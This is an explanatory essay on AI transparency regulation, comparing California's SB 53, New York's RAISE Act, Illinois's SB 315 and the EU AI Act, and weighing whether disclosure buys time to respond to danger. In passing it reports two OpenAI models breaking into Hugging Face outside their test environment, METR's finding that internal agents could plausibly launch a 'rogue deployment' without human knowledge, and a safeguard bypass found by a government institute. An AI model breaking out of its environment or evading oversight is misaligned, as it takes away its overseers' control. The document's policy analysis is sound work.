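# AI transparency regulation as a means of timely response to concerning developments

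## What AI transparency rules are and whom they cover

AI transparency regulation requires those who build or use artificial intelligence to disclose what they are doing. A company that develops an advanced AI model knows what the model can do, how it behaved in testing and what has gone wrong with it, but regulators and the public know only what the company chooses to tell them and what they can work out by using the product. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi (2026) describes the dilemma this creates for lawmakers: acting early may entrench a bad policy, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. Disclosure rules are one way to help with this dilemma, because they produce evidence for later policy.

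The gap showed in July 2026, when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models that was outside their test environment. Brando Benifei, who had led work on the EU's AI Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai).

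### How a frontier model comes into use

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It consists largely of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Developers set the weights through training, in which computers repeatedly run the model on a very large and varied body of data, compare its predictions with the data, and adjust the weights slightly. The first training run can use thousands of specialised chips for months.

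Developers then train the model further. In fine-tuning, they use narrower material, such as examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training reinforces the behaviour that earned high scores. Meanwhile, the developer's staff, sometimes with outside evaluators, test whether the model could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network, and whether it tries to get round the controls on it.

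Next, the developer often deploys the model internally, where staff use it, for instance to write code or do AI research, before any customer has it. Some models are never released outside the company. Release means giving outsiders access, either through an app or paid interface or by publishing the weights for download.

Outsiders can examine a model directly only after release, when anyone with an account can probe it and publish what they find. Even then, an account reveals nothing about the training data or about safeguards that failed during development. Outsiders depend on the company's own statements, leaks, and invitations to evaluate a model early to learn about anything before release. Legal definitions also treat release as the dividing line. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use,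 excluding access given mainly for evaluation. A disclosure duty triggered by deployment therefore applies only at release, so legislators who want information about a model earlier have to write separate duties.

### Disclosure and its neighbours

Transparency regulation requires companies to disclose information but does not dictate how they build or use AI. California's SB 53 is a fairly pure example. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from the last days before the bill passed, notes that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures but requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. A company with weak safety practices would therefore seem to comply if it described them accurately.

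Licensing bars anyone from acting until an authority permits it, as when a drug company must wait for a regulator's approval before selling a new medicine. A safety standard sets substantive requirements that bind a developer whether or not it reports anything. New York's legislature passed one in June 2025 in the first version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which would have barred the release of models that pose certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Liability law mostly applies after harm has occurred and determines who pays. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that never became law, included liability for AI developers, which the Carnegie Endowment counts among the bill's most controversial provisions. Voluntary openness is disclosure that a company can stop whenever it likes. The major developers were publishing safety frameworks (accounts of how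 they assess and limit catastrophic risk) before any of these laws required them to.

Actual statutes mix these types. SB 53 is a disclosure law, but it also regulates conduct by requiring a large developer to comply with the framework it writes and publishes, and the state can fine one that does not. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the final text of the RAISE Act, comes close to licensing. It forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. "Registration" is a better word, though, because the statement covers ownership, addresses and contacts, and the section gives the state no power to reject it on the grounds that a model looks dangerous. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also called SB 315, contains almost the same clause.

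The EU's AI Act goes furthest beyond disclosure. It requires providers of the most advanced models to address risks of large-scale harm as well as report on them. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the European Commission can also obtain access to models for evaluation and order corrective measures.

"Transparency" is also often used to mean explainability or the release of model weights. Explainability concerns why a model produced a particular output. Researchers can explain this only in part for today's frontier models, and SB 53 does not require developers to explain it. Releasing weights lets anyone download and run a model, but people cannot learn from the weights how the model did in tests for dangerous abilities or what accidents happened during development. Transparency rules can also cover developers that keep their weights secret. SB 53, for example, requires large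 developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft.

### To whom, and when

Some disclosures are public, such as the model report, which a developer publishes when it releases a model and which covers the model's uses, tests and risks. Others go to a regulator in confidence. For example, California's large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and SB 53 exempts the summaries from the state's public records law.

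A third audience is the people affected by an AI system. Under EU rules that began to apply in August 2026, chatbots must disclose that they are machines and deepfakes must carry labels, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. In an example from 高, a shop that uses cameras to read customers' expressions and target advertising at them must put up a sign. Such notices help people decide how to treat the systems and content they encounter, but they do little to warn a government about a dangerous model, so the EU's other disclosure rules matter more for that purpose.

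The rules also differ in when they require disclosure. A safety framework is a standing disclosure that stays on the company's website and that the company reviews at least once a year. Internal-use summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. Other duties are triggered by a release, an accident, or a demand from the regulator. The EU's AI Office, the Commission body that enforces the rules for general-purpose models, made its first formal demands on 29 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set of requests concerned the safety and security of models, and another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Such demands can obtain facts that no standing document contains, but only if the regulator already knows enough to ask.

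### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In the United States, companies' disclosure about frontier models was at first voluntary. In SB 53's opening findings, California's legislature credits the major developers with making safety frameworks an industry practice, but says that not all of them report consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

State Senator Scott Wiener had first proposed a stronger bill, SB 1047. Introduced in February 2024, it would have required developers of the most powerful models to keep the ability to shut them down promptly, test them for safety and undergo yearly third-party audits, according to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. Both chambers passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to objections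 from the technology industry. Newsom then convened a working group on frontier models, which published its final report in June 2025. Wiener wrote the group's recommendations into SB 53.

Legislators made concessions to that bill's opponents, according to the committee's analysis. They raised the revenue threshold for a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030. They also removed risk assessments of internal use from the public disclosures, leaving only the confidential summaries. Newsom signed the amended bill on September 29, 2025.

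New York amended its RAISE Act to match California's law more closely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' commentary. The original covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. The final version drops the ban on risky releases and, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), adopts California's definition and much of its text.

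In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute report that compares the three state laws, John Bailey makes a principled case for starting with disclosure. He argues that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. But lawmakers in California and New York began with rules about conduct and turned to disclosure after a veto or a negotiation. They adopted transparency rules because those could pass, so the adoption is weak evidence that transparency is enough.

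### Who falls under the four laws

The three state laws use the same thresholds for training compute and revenue. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic), including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is a company that has trained or begun to train such a model, so coverage can start before the model is finished. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

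Most of the duties fall on large developers. Smaller ones must publish a basic report with each release and report serious incidents, but the main penalty clause in each of the three acts applies only to large developers. A company with little revenue could train a model above the threshold, publish nothing, and face no fine under that clause.

The subject matter is also narrow, because the risk provisions cover only "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

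The EU's AI Act covers more developers. All providers of general-purpose models must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses "systemic risk", and it places extra duties on the model's provider. Providers must also keep technical documentation, unless their model is free and open-source and poses no systemic risk.

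| Law | Who is covered | Threshold | Start | Maximum penalty | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers; most duties on large ones | More than 10^26 operations; "large" above $500 million revenue | January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation (large developers only) | California Legislature; Broadband Breakfast |
| New York, RAISE Act (final form, March 2026) | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York; exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities | Same | January 1, 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one (large developers only); $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement | New York State Senate |
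| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | Same | January 1, 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 | Same as New York | Illinois General Assembly |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | All providers that supply the EU market; extra duties for models with systemic risk | Presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 operations | Duties from August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | Wilson Sonsini; 高 |

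The Illinois act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its framework and audit requirements don't start until 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes these dates in much the same way. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* differs, listing 2028 for model reports, incident reports and whistleblower protections as well.

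The EU and California penalties differ more than they appear to in the table. The EU's maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for developers with turnover above €500 million. A company with turnover of €10 billion risks a fine of up to €300 million. In California, a company with revenue of $10 billion risks $1 million per violation, or 0.01% of its revenue. Fines of that size seem unlikely to change a company's behaviour, though a public lawsuit by the attorney general might.

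Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* interprets the state laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in California, New York or Illinois, which includes every major developer in the world. The July 2026 article also says that only a handful of models had passed 10^26 operations by then, and that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

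Computing power is a convenient measure because a developer can usually tell before training starts whether the law will apply. It is also a rough measure, because it counts what goes into a model, while the danger comes from what the model can do. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that an overly broad definition will burden relatively benign models. California's legislature was also concerned about covering too few models, and acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models behind the frontier, or from smaller companies, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk. The act therefore requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions every year, with the first recommendations due by January 1, 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

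More laws may follow. In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the Frontier Act. *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) calls it the strongest federal proposal yet. On November 18 California published recommendations for new legislation, including safety and security standards (Varona, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, 2026). If the legislature takes them up, the state will move back toward the kind of rule that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

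### Narrow systems

An AI system built for one kind of task, such as ranking job applicants or scoring credit, falls under different laws. These laws apply because of how the system is used or what personal data goes into it, and they aim to protect fairness or privacy. Colorado's AI Act, as signed in May 2024, put duties on developers and users of "high-risk" systems that help make decisions about employment, housing, credit, insurance or education, according to the National Law Review. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed many of its own rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. High-risk status does not depend on the number of operations used in training, so a simple scoring program that a small firm bought off the shelf can qualify.

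## The argument that disclosure buys time to respond

The main argument for disclosure duties is that they buy time. Suppose a model acquires a dangerous ability in March, and someone uses it to cause harm in September. A government that hears of the ability in April has five months to prepare. A government that first hears of it through the harm has none. The argument has five premises:

1. Dangerous developments can arise inside a company before outsiders could notice them.
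2. Companies will not reliably disclose such developments unless the law makes them.
3. A disclosure can arrive, and its readers can understand it, before the harm occurs.
4. Someone will then be able and willing to act.
5. While the danger is deeply uncertain, disclosure costs less than acting blindly or waiting.

The law provides no useful time to respond unless premises 1 to 4 all hold. If each held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold only 41% of the time. So disclosure could often fail to provide that time even if every premise looked fairly strong. Premise 5 is a comparison, and it can hold even if one or more of the first four often fail, provided that disclosure imposes little burden.

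### The dilemma behind the argument

The underlying problem is known as the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change early on, but nobody knows then what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

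The internet is a good example, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) discusses it at length. Its early designers wrote protocols for a small community whose members trusted each other. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program intended to count the machines on the network. It copied itself onto 5–10% of them within a day, and Morris could not stop it. Researchers had known of the weaknesses for years, but policymakers responded to incidents one at a time, and the flaws were locked in by the time the internet became a commercial network.

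The California Report, written by Governor Newsom's working group, endorses no particular bill. It starts from the "evidence dilemma", a term it takes from an international scientific report on AI safety led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The dilemma is whether governments should act early on thin evidence or wait for better evidence and risk a sudden leap in AI capabilities that makes the harm impossible to contain.

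The two dilemmas are similar, but Collingridge was mostly worried about technology becoming entrenched over decades, while the evidence dilemma also covers harm that arrives suddenly. Bommasani and colleagues propose policies to generate evidence through public disclosure, access for outside researchers, and a system for reporting harmful events. They also argue that evidence should include predictions as well as observed harm, since people can know what a nuclear weapon would do without watching it explode.

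Collingridge had little faith in better forecasting and advised keeping a technology easy to change even after it has spread. If he was right, disclosure addresses only part of the problem, because a government that learns of a danger early also needs the means to respond.

### Four proposals and their different reasons

Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark made an early version of this argument about AI in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021). They wanted governments to build their own capacity to measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society, so that officials could spot harmful uses and sudden advances early. That approach relies on what a government can observe for itself and works best when developers publish their research.

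Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, still disagreed about SB 1047 when they wrote the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). But they agreed that the public could not deliberate about a technology without knowing what companies were building. They warned that a company could build a system of world-changing capability almost entirely in secret, and that this would be a concentration of power incompatible with republican government.

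Their four measures were:

- telling the public when a developer first observes a major new capability
- publishing the goals and principles that a model is trained to follow
- publishing the developer's case that its models are safe, with redactions where necessary
- protecting whistleblowers

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) focus more on getting information to people who can use it. They want reporting to make governments and others aware of risks, push developers towards better safety practices, and give regulators enough information to write sensible rules. Under their scheme, only governments would learn how a company trains its models. Information about risks, accidents, near misses and safeguards would go to governments, independent experts and other developers, but a developer would receive it only if it contributed its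 own.

Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, suggests moving disclosure earlier, so that companies report before a big training run begins. They would give its expected dates, the computing power and data involved, the capability they expect, and who will test the model. Governments and outside testers could then prepare in advance. Officials could also check the figures against each other, because computing power, data and capability have known statistical relationships. For example, they would have reason to question a company that reports an enormous training run but predicts a modest model.

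These reasons support different laws. A confidential report to a competent agency may be enough if the purpose is to warn. It would mostly fail if the purpose is democratic control, as it is for Ball and Kokotajlo, because the public would still not know what was being built.

### Can dangers arise unseen?

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) that dangerous abilities can emerge unpredictably and go undetected. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, now has more direct evidence. In the first half of 2026 it gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded, according to its *Progress Report* (2026), that agents inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without humans knowing. Users of the companies'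 public products could hardly have established this.

METR then spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, studying how fast its AI was improving. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR put most of the speed-up down to the use of AI in research. Some of the models involved were not public: training runs for three of them finished between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

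Outsiders already had some information, but only because Anthropic chose to publish it. The document accompanying its Haiku 5.5 model gave a figure of 1.7, and METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. The 1.7 is well inside METR's confidence interval, so the numbers alone don't show that the public was badly misled. Still, in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that outside observers and policymakers struggle to judge the rate of progress because most research happens inside the labs.

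A more serious problem is that the developer may not notice the danger either. It can't report an ability that its tests miss. Publishing the tests helps somewhat, because an outside expert may see that they were too easy or left something out, but a disclosure law mostly reveals what developers already know.

### Would companies tell anyone without a law?

Tobacco and oil companies are the standard examples of companies that did not disclose the risks they knew about. Bommasani and colleagues describe how cigarette makers confirmed the harms of smoking in their own research while paying for public statements that stressed uncertainty. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future warming with 63–83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. The California Report states that it does not attribute the same motives to AI companies.

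AI companies published safety frameworks before any law required them, and Anthropic invited METR in. Most of what the public knows about the speed-up at Anthropic comes from voluntary disclosure, which counts against the claim that companies won't disclose unasked.

Voluntary disclosure is patchy. In 2024, a transparency index of 14 major developers gave them average scores of 34% for training data, 31% for measures to reduce risk and 15% for the effects of their models after release. Companies also choose how to word what they disclose. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version added that exceeding a factor of two overall seemed plausible. Using figures in the private version, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator. The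 public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, which was just under two and which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But METR judged that the public document "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

There is also a case for a legal duty to disclose even if every developer acts in good faith. A company that reports an accident or a worrying test result may lose customers, and it gains little if its rivals stay quiet. Kolt and colleagues list this as a coordination problem, because developers may hold back unless they are assured that their competitors will be equally exposed. A law that binds all developers provides that assurance.

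However, a company that must disclose its safety test results may prefer to test less thoroughly if those results could be used against it in court. Kolt and colleagues suggest protecting companies from liability that arises from reporting. That would remove one of the penalties for being candid, but it would also weaken the deterrent against staying ignorant, so lawmakers have to decide how far the protection should go.

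### The timing condition

Lead time is the time between the moment a development could first be noticed and the moment it causes harm. Four things have to happen within it. The company has to detect the development, report it to someone, and wait while that person works out what it means, and then somebody has to act. Disclosure can prevent the harm only if

*detection time + reporting time + assessment time + action time < lead time.*

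A report also goes out of date while people wait for it and read it. One way to measure how quickly is METR's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, at which a model succeeds half the time. If the time horizon doubles every *d* days, a report that is *a* days old understates the current time horizon by a factor of 2^(*a*/*d*).

If a figure doubles every four months, a three-month-old report understates the current value by a factor of about 1.7, and a 15-day-old report by about 1.1. Four months is a reasonable round number, since METR (2026) estimated the doubling time at 131 days for models since 2023 (confidence interval 107 to 161 days). Using only models since 2024 gives 89 days, and the 2019 to 2025 trend gives about 196 days.

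| Doubling time | Report 15 days old | Report 91 days old |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 89 days (models since 2024) | 1.12 | 2.03 |
| 122 days (four months) | 1.09 | 1.68 |
| 131 days (models since 2023) | 1.08 | 1.62 |
| 196 days (2019 to 2025) | 1.05 | 1.38 |

These factors describe the length of certain software tasks. A model that can do tasks twice as long is not twice as dangerous, and a dangerous capability might appear suddenly or not at all. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the trend also exaggerates progress on real work, because the length of task that AI could reliably do inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. If Naam is right, old reports are less misleading than the table suggests.

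The full condition is harder to meet. In an invented case, a developer needs 14 days to test a new model and confirms a dangerous ability just after sending its quarterly summary, so the next one is 90 days away. Outside assessment then takes 78 days, as long as METR worked at Anthropic (12 August to 29 October). That makes 182 days before anyone has acted. If acting means passing a law, it might take another 198 days, the time between the California Report and SB 53 taking effect, which was fairly quick. Over the total of 380 days, the task length would grow more than sevenfold at METR's 131-day doubling time.

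If the developer has to report within 15 days and a regulator with existing powers can act in 30, the total falls to 137 days, and the task length only about doubles in that time. More than half of those days are spent on assessment, so hiring more people who can assess the reports would then save much more time than speeding up the reports. A narrow question, such as whether a model can break into a power company's network, might take much less time to assess than the broad one METR studied. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that even a routine measurement of one model usually takes at least one to two weeks.

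METR's published reviews suggest that slow assessment is a problem. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, 113 days later. METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report (METR, 2026), published in May, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey whose questions were too coarse. Neither delay seems to have mattered, but if a more dangerous model had left two months to respond, a public warning this slow would have come too late.

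Reporting earlier is the other way to satisfy the condition. A company that reports before training begins, as Belfield proposes, gives governments the months of the training run as extra time to prepare. Such early reports are less accurate, because the company can only predict what the model will be able to do.

### Noise and false alarms

Early signals are also noisy. In early 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). An official could not have told from that estimate whether the model had crossed a 24-hour threshold. METR has since warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

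False alarms are a bigger problem when real dangers are rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 reports concern a real danger, and that reviewers catch 90% of those but also raise the alarm over 10% of the harmless ones. They will raise 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so only about one alarm in six will be correct. After a few dozen false alarms, officials may well stop listening. They may also overreact to one and ban something useful.

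I don't think this refutes the argument, but it limits what an alarm should trigger. Five false alarms for each real one is tolerable if an alarm leads to another week of testing, but not if it shuts a company down.

### Would anyone act?

Kolt and colleagues argue that before a government body can use safety reports, it needs secure handling of sensitive information, technical competence, the resources and legal authority to respond, and enough independence to respond impartially. They describe this combination as a new capability that governments will have to develop. A disclosure law can take effect long before the agency that receives the reports has any of these.

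Governments may also be unwilling to act on what they learn from disclosure. Strong evidence that cigarettes cause cancer appeared in the 1950s, and the US Surgeon General confirmed the link in 1964, yet the first American regulation, in 1966, required only a one-line warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI developers to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, but President Trump disagreed with it, as The Indian Express reports. More information would not necessarily change his mind.

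Defenders of disclosure can answer that many useful responses don't require a president's agreement. Belfield mentions cybersecurity agencies preparing for attacks, police preparing for criminal misuse, and outside testers freeing up staff. A state attorney general or a large customer can act too. These responses would reduce many kinds of harm but would not stop a company from training a model it could not control.

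To respond to a concerning development, a government needs means of control that may be disappearing. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which are hard to hide, but a cluster of a few chips can run the finished model. Once a dangerous model exists, other countries could not verify that its owner had deleted every copy. Better methods also reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability, by a factor of 3 to 60 each year according to the estimates Barnett cites. A training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need only 10 in a little over six years at the slower rate, or in about 20 months at the faster rate.

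The time to act can run out before any harm occurs. A warning that comes after a dangerous model's weights are public is too late to prevent the release, even if the model has not yet caused damage. Barnett recommends taking steps now that use relatively few resources and keep restraint possible later. This fits Collingridge's advice, and it suggests that a government relying on disclosure should prepare its response before it receives the first alarming report.

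### Is disclosure cheaper than the alternatives?

Forecasts for the next decade of AI range from a change about as large as word processing to machines that generally surpass people. Strict rules would be a waste if the first forecast is right, but waiting to regulate could be disastrous if the second is. Ball and Kokotajlo favour transparency because it has a smaller downside than other regulation and can win support from people who disagree about the forecasts.

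The direct burden of disclosure is paperwork. Belfield argues that this is small for a frontier developer, which already knows when, where and how it will train a model and spends far more on training than on documenting it. This argument is convincing for facts the company already has, but less so for new tests or for similar reports to several governments in different formats.

Compliance would burden small companies more, because its cost does not shrink in proportion to revenue. If reporting cost $2 million a year, it would take 0.4% of revenue from a company earning $500 million and 20% from one earning $10 million. A uniform duty could thus protect established developers from new competitors. The state laws largely avoid this by placing most duties on large developers, though this leaves smaller developers exempt from those duties.

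A more worrying drawback is that disclosure might speed up the race it is meant to make safer. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that openness about safety measures and goals was plausibly good, but that openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could tighten the competition. A developer six months ahead of its rivals can spend six months on safety without falling behind. If its disclosures help them catch up by four months, it can spend only two.

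METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. McCandlish said that publishing what drove the speed-up would risk giving others a road map, and that the information was also commercially sensitive. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed, and because of the redactions they have to take METR's conclusions largely on trust.

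The racing objection applies mainly to public disclosure of methods. Ball and Kokotajlo would have a company announce that a model had reached a capability without explaining how, and Kolt and colleagues would share training details only with governments. Neither proposal removes the problem completely. Merely learning that something is possible can encourage rivals to try it, and a government can leak secrets or use them in its own race. These risks are reasons to be careful about what is disclosed and to whom, but the case for telling a regulator about test results and accidents remains strong.

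The last objection is that a disclosure law may take the place of firmer rules. Legislators can say that they have dealt with AI, and companies can point to their published documents when someone proposes a safety standard. According to Bommasani and colleagues, something similar happened with tobacco, when weaker federal regulation pre-empted more assertive efforts by the states, such as a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on cigarette packets.

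Few scholars who argue for disclosure want it to stand alone. Anderljung and colleagues treat reporting as one of three building blocks, along with safety standards and ways to enforce them. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, Scott Singer and colleagues write that American AI law should not end with SB 53. Legislators may still stop at disclosure, whatever these scholars intend. California has since recommended safety and security standards, so its disclosure law has not ended the discussion there. A federal law that imposed weak disclosure duties and barred the states from going further would be much closer to the tobacco case.

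Disclosure is therefore fairly clearly better than waiting, at least for large developers and for information that goes to a regulator. Whether it is better than firmer action depends on how much is already known. The British government's Stern Review put the losses from unchecked climate change at 5–20% of GDP a year and the cost of cutting emissions at about 1%. With estimates like those, collecting more evidence is a poor reason to delay. Where an AI danger is that well understood, a government should act on it directly and use disclosure for the dangers it can't yet judge.

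## Published safety frameworks and model reports

Safety frameworks and model reports are the main public disclosures. A company makes promises in its framework and describes what it did for a particular model in the model report, so readers can check one against the other. In California, a large developer that breaks its promises risks a fine.

Each company writes its own safety rules. Publishing them creates a record, so the company can't later claim it promised something else, and a ban on false statements prohibits it from misdescribing what it did. The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, has long policed privacy policies in a similar way. Companies mostly decide what to promise about customers' data, and the agency can treat a broken promise as deception. This approach doesn't require officials who know how to make an AI model safe, but a company can limit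 its obligations by promising little.

### What SB 53 requires

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act in AGORA's online collection of AI laws, lists ten matters that a large developer's framework must address. The most important is how the developer defines capability thresholds (the points at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk) and tests whether a model has reached them. The framework must also describe the mitigations based on those tests, and how the developer reviews the tests and mitigations before it releases a model or uses it extensively internally.

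Four more items concern particular safeguards:

- the use of outside assessors
- the security of unreleased weights
- the response to critical safety incidents
- the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets round the controls on it

The other three are organisational: which standards the developer follows, how it makes sure staff carry out the framework, and when it will update the document.

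A developer must describe how it "approaches" each item, so a developer that used no outside assessors could probably satisfy the item on outside assessors by saying so.

Every frontier developer must publish the model report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and output types the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the framework. They can put all this in a longer document, such as the system cards they already publish.

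The act bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from making such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. Both bans exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The penalty clause lists failure to comply with the framework as a separate violation, which the exemption does not cover. A company that honestly misread its own framework might therefore be excused for misstating its compliance, but not for the breach itself. Only the attorney general can sue, so a watchdog that finds a breach can only complain about it.

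### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow California's act closely, so a developer should be able to use largely the same framework and model reports in all three states. The main additional requirements are New York's disclosure statement and Illinois's audits.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's binding duties. Signatories send their full framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, while the public may get only summaries. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, is both the company's framework under California's SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the code. The AI Office can therefore learn things from the full documents that Californian officials and the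 public cannot.

The code also covers more kinds of risk than SB 53. OpenAI's document includes harmful manipulation, such as election interference, which SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out. A framework text that METR (2025) published with links to the code defines the relevant risks as those that could foreseeably cause large-scale harm to public health, safety or security, among other things, without setting a fixed number of deaths as a threshold.

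The code also requires developers to decide whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable and to justify that decision. According to OpenAI's document, the justification includes the conditions under which it might stop being valid. OpenAI says it will update a model report if it has reason to think the basis for accepting the risk has been materially undermined, and will check every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. SB 53 requires a new report only for a new or substantially modified model. If researchers discovered a dangerous use of an unchanged model four months after release, the EU's approach would be more likely to produce an updated report.

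### Which items could warn of danger

SB 53 mostly requires routine information from smaller developers, such as a list of supported languages. Most of the items that could warn of danger are required only of large developers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) shows what those items can contain. It accompanied a programming model released on February 5, 2026.

| Item | Value as a warning | What the GPT-5.3-Codex card disclosed |
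| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability thresholds | High | The first model to pass all three of OpenAI's thresholds for cyberattack skills |
| Test results | High | Success in 80% of simulated network attacks, against 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex |
| Mitigations | High, if the developer admits their weaknesses | Monitoring of internal use that took place after the event and could not prevent harm |
| Role of outside evaluators | Moderate | A British government institute found a way past the misuse safeguards in about 10 hours |
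| Intended uses and restrictions | Low | A model for programming, not conversation |
| Release date, languages, output types, contact details | None | Routine |

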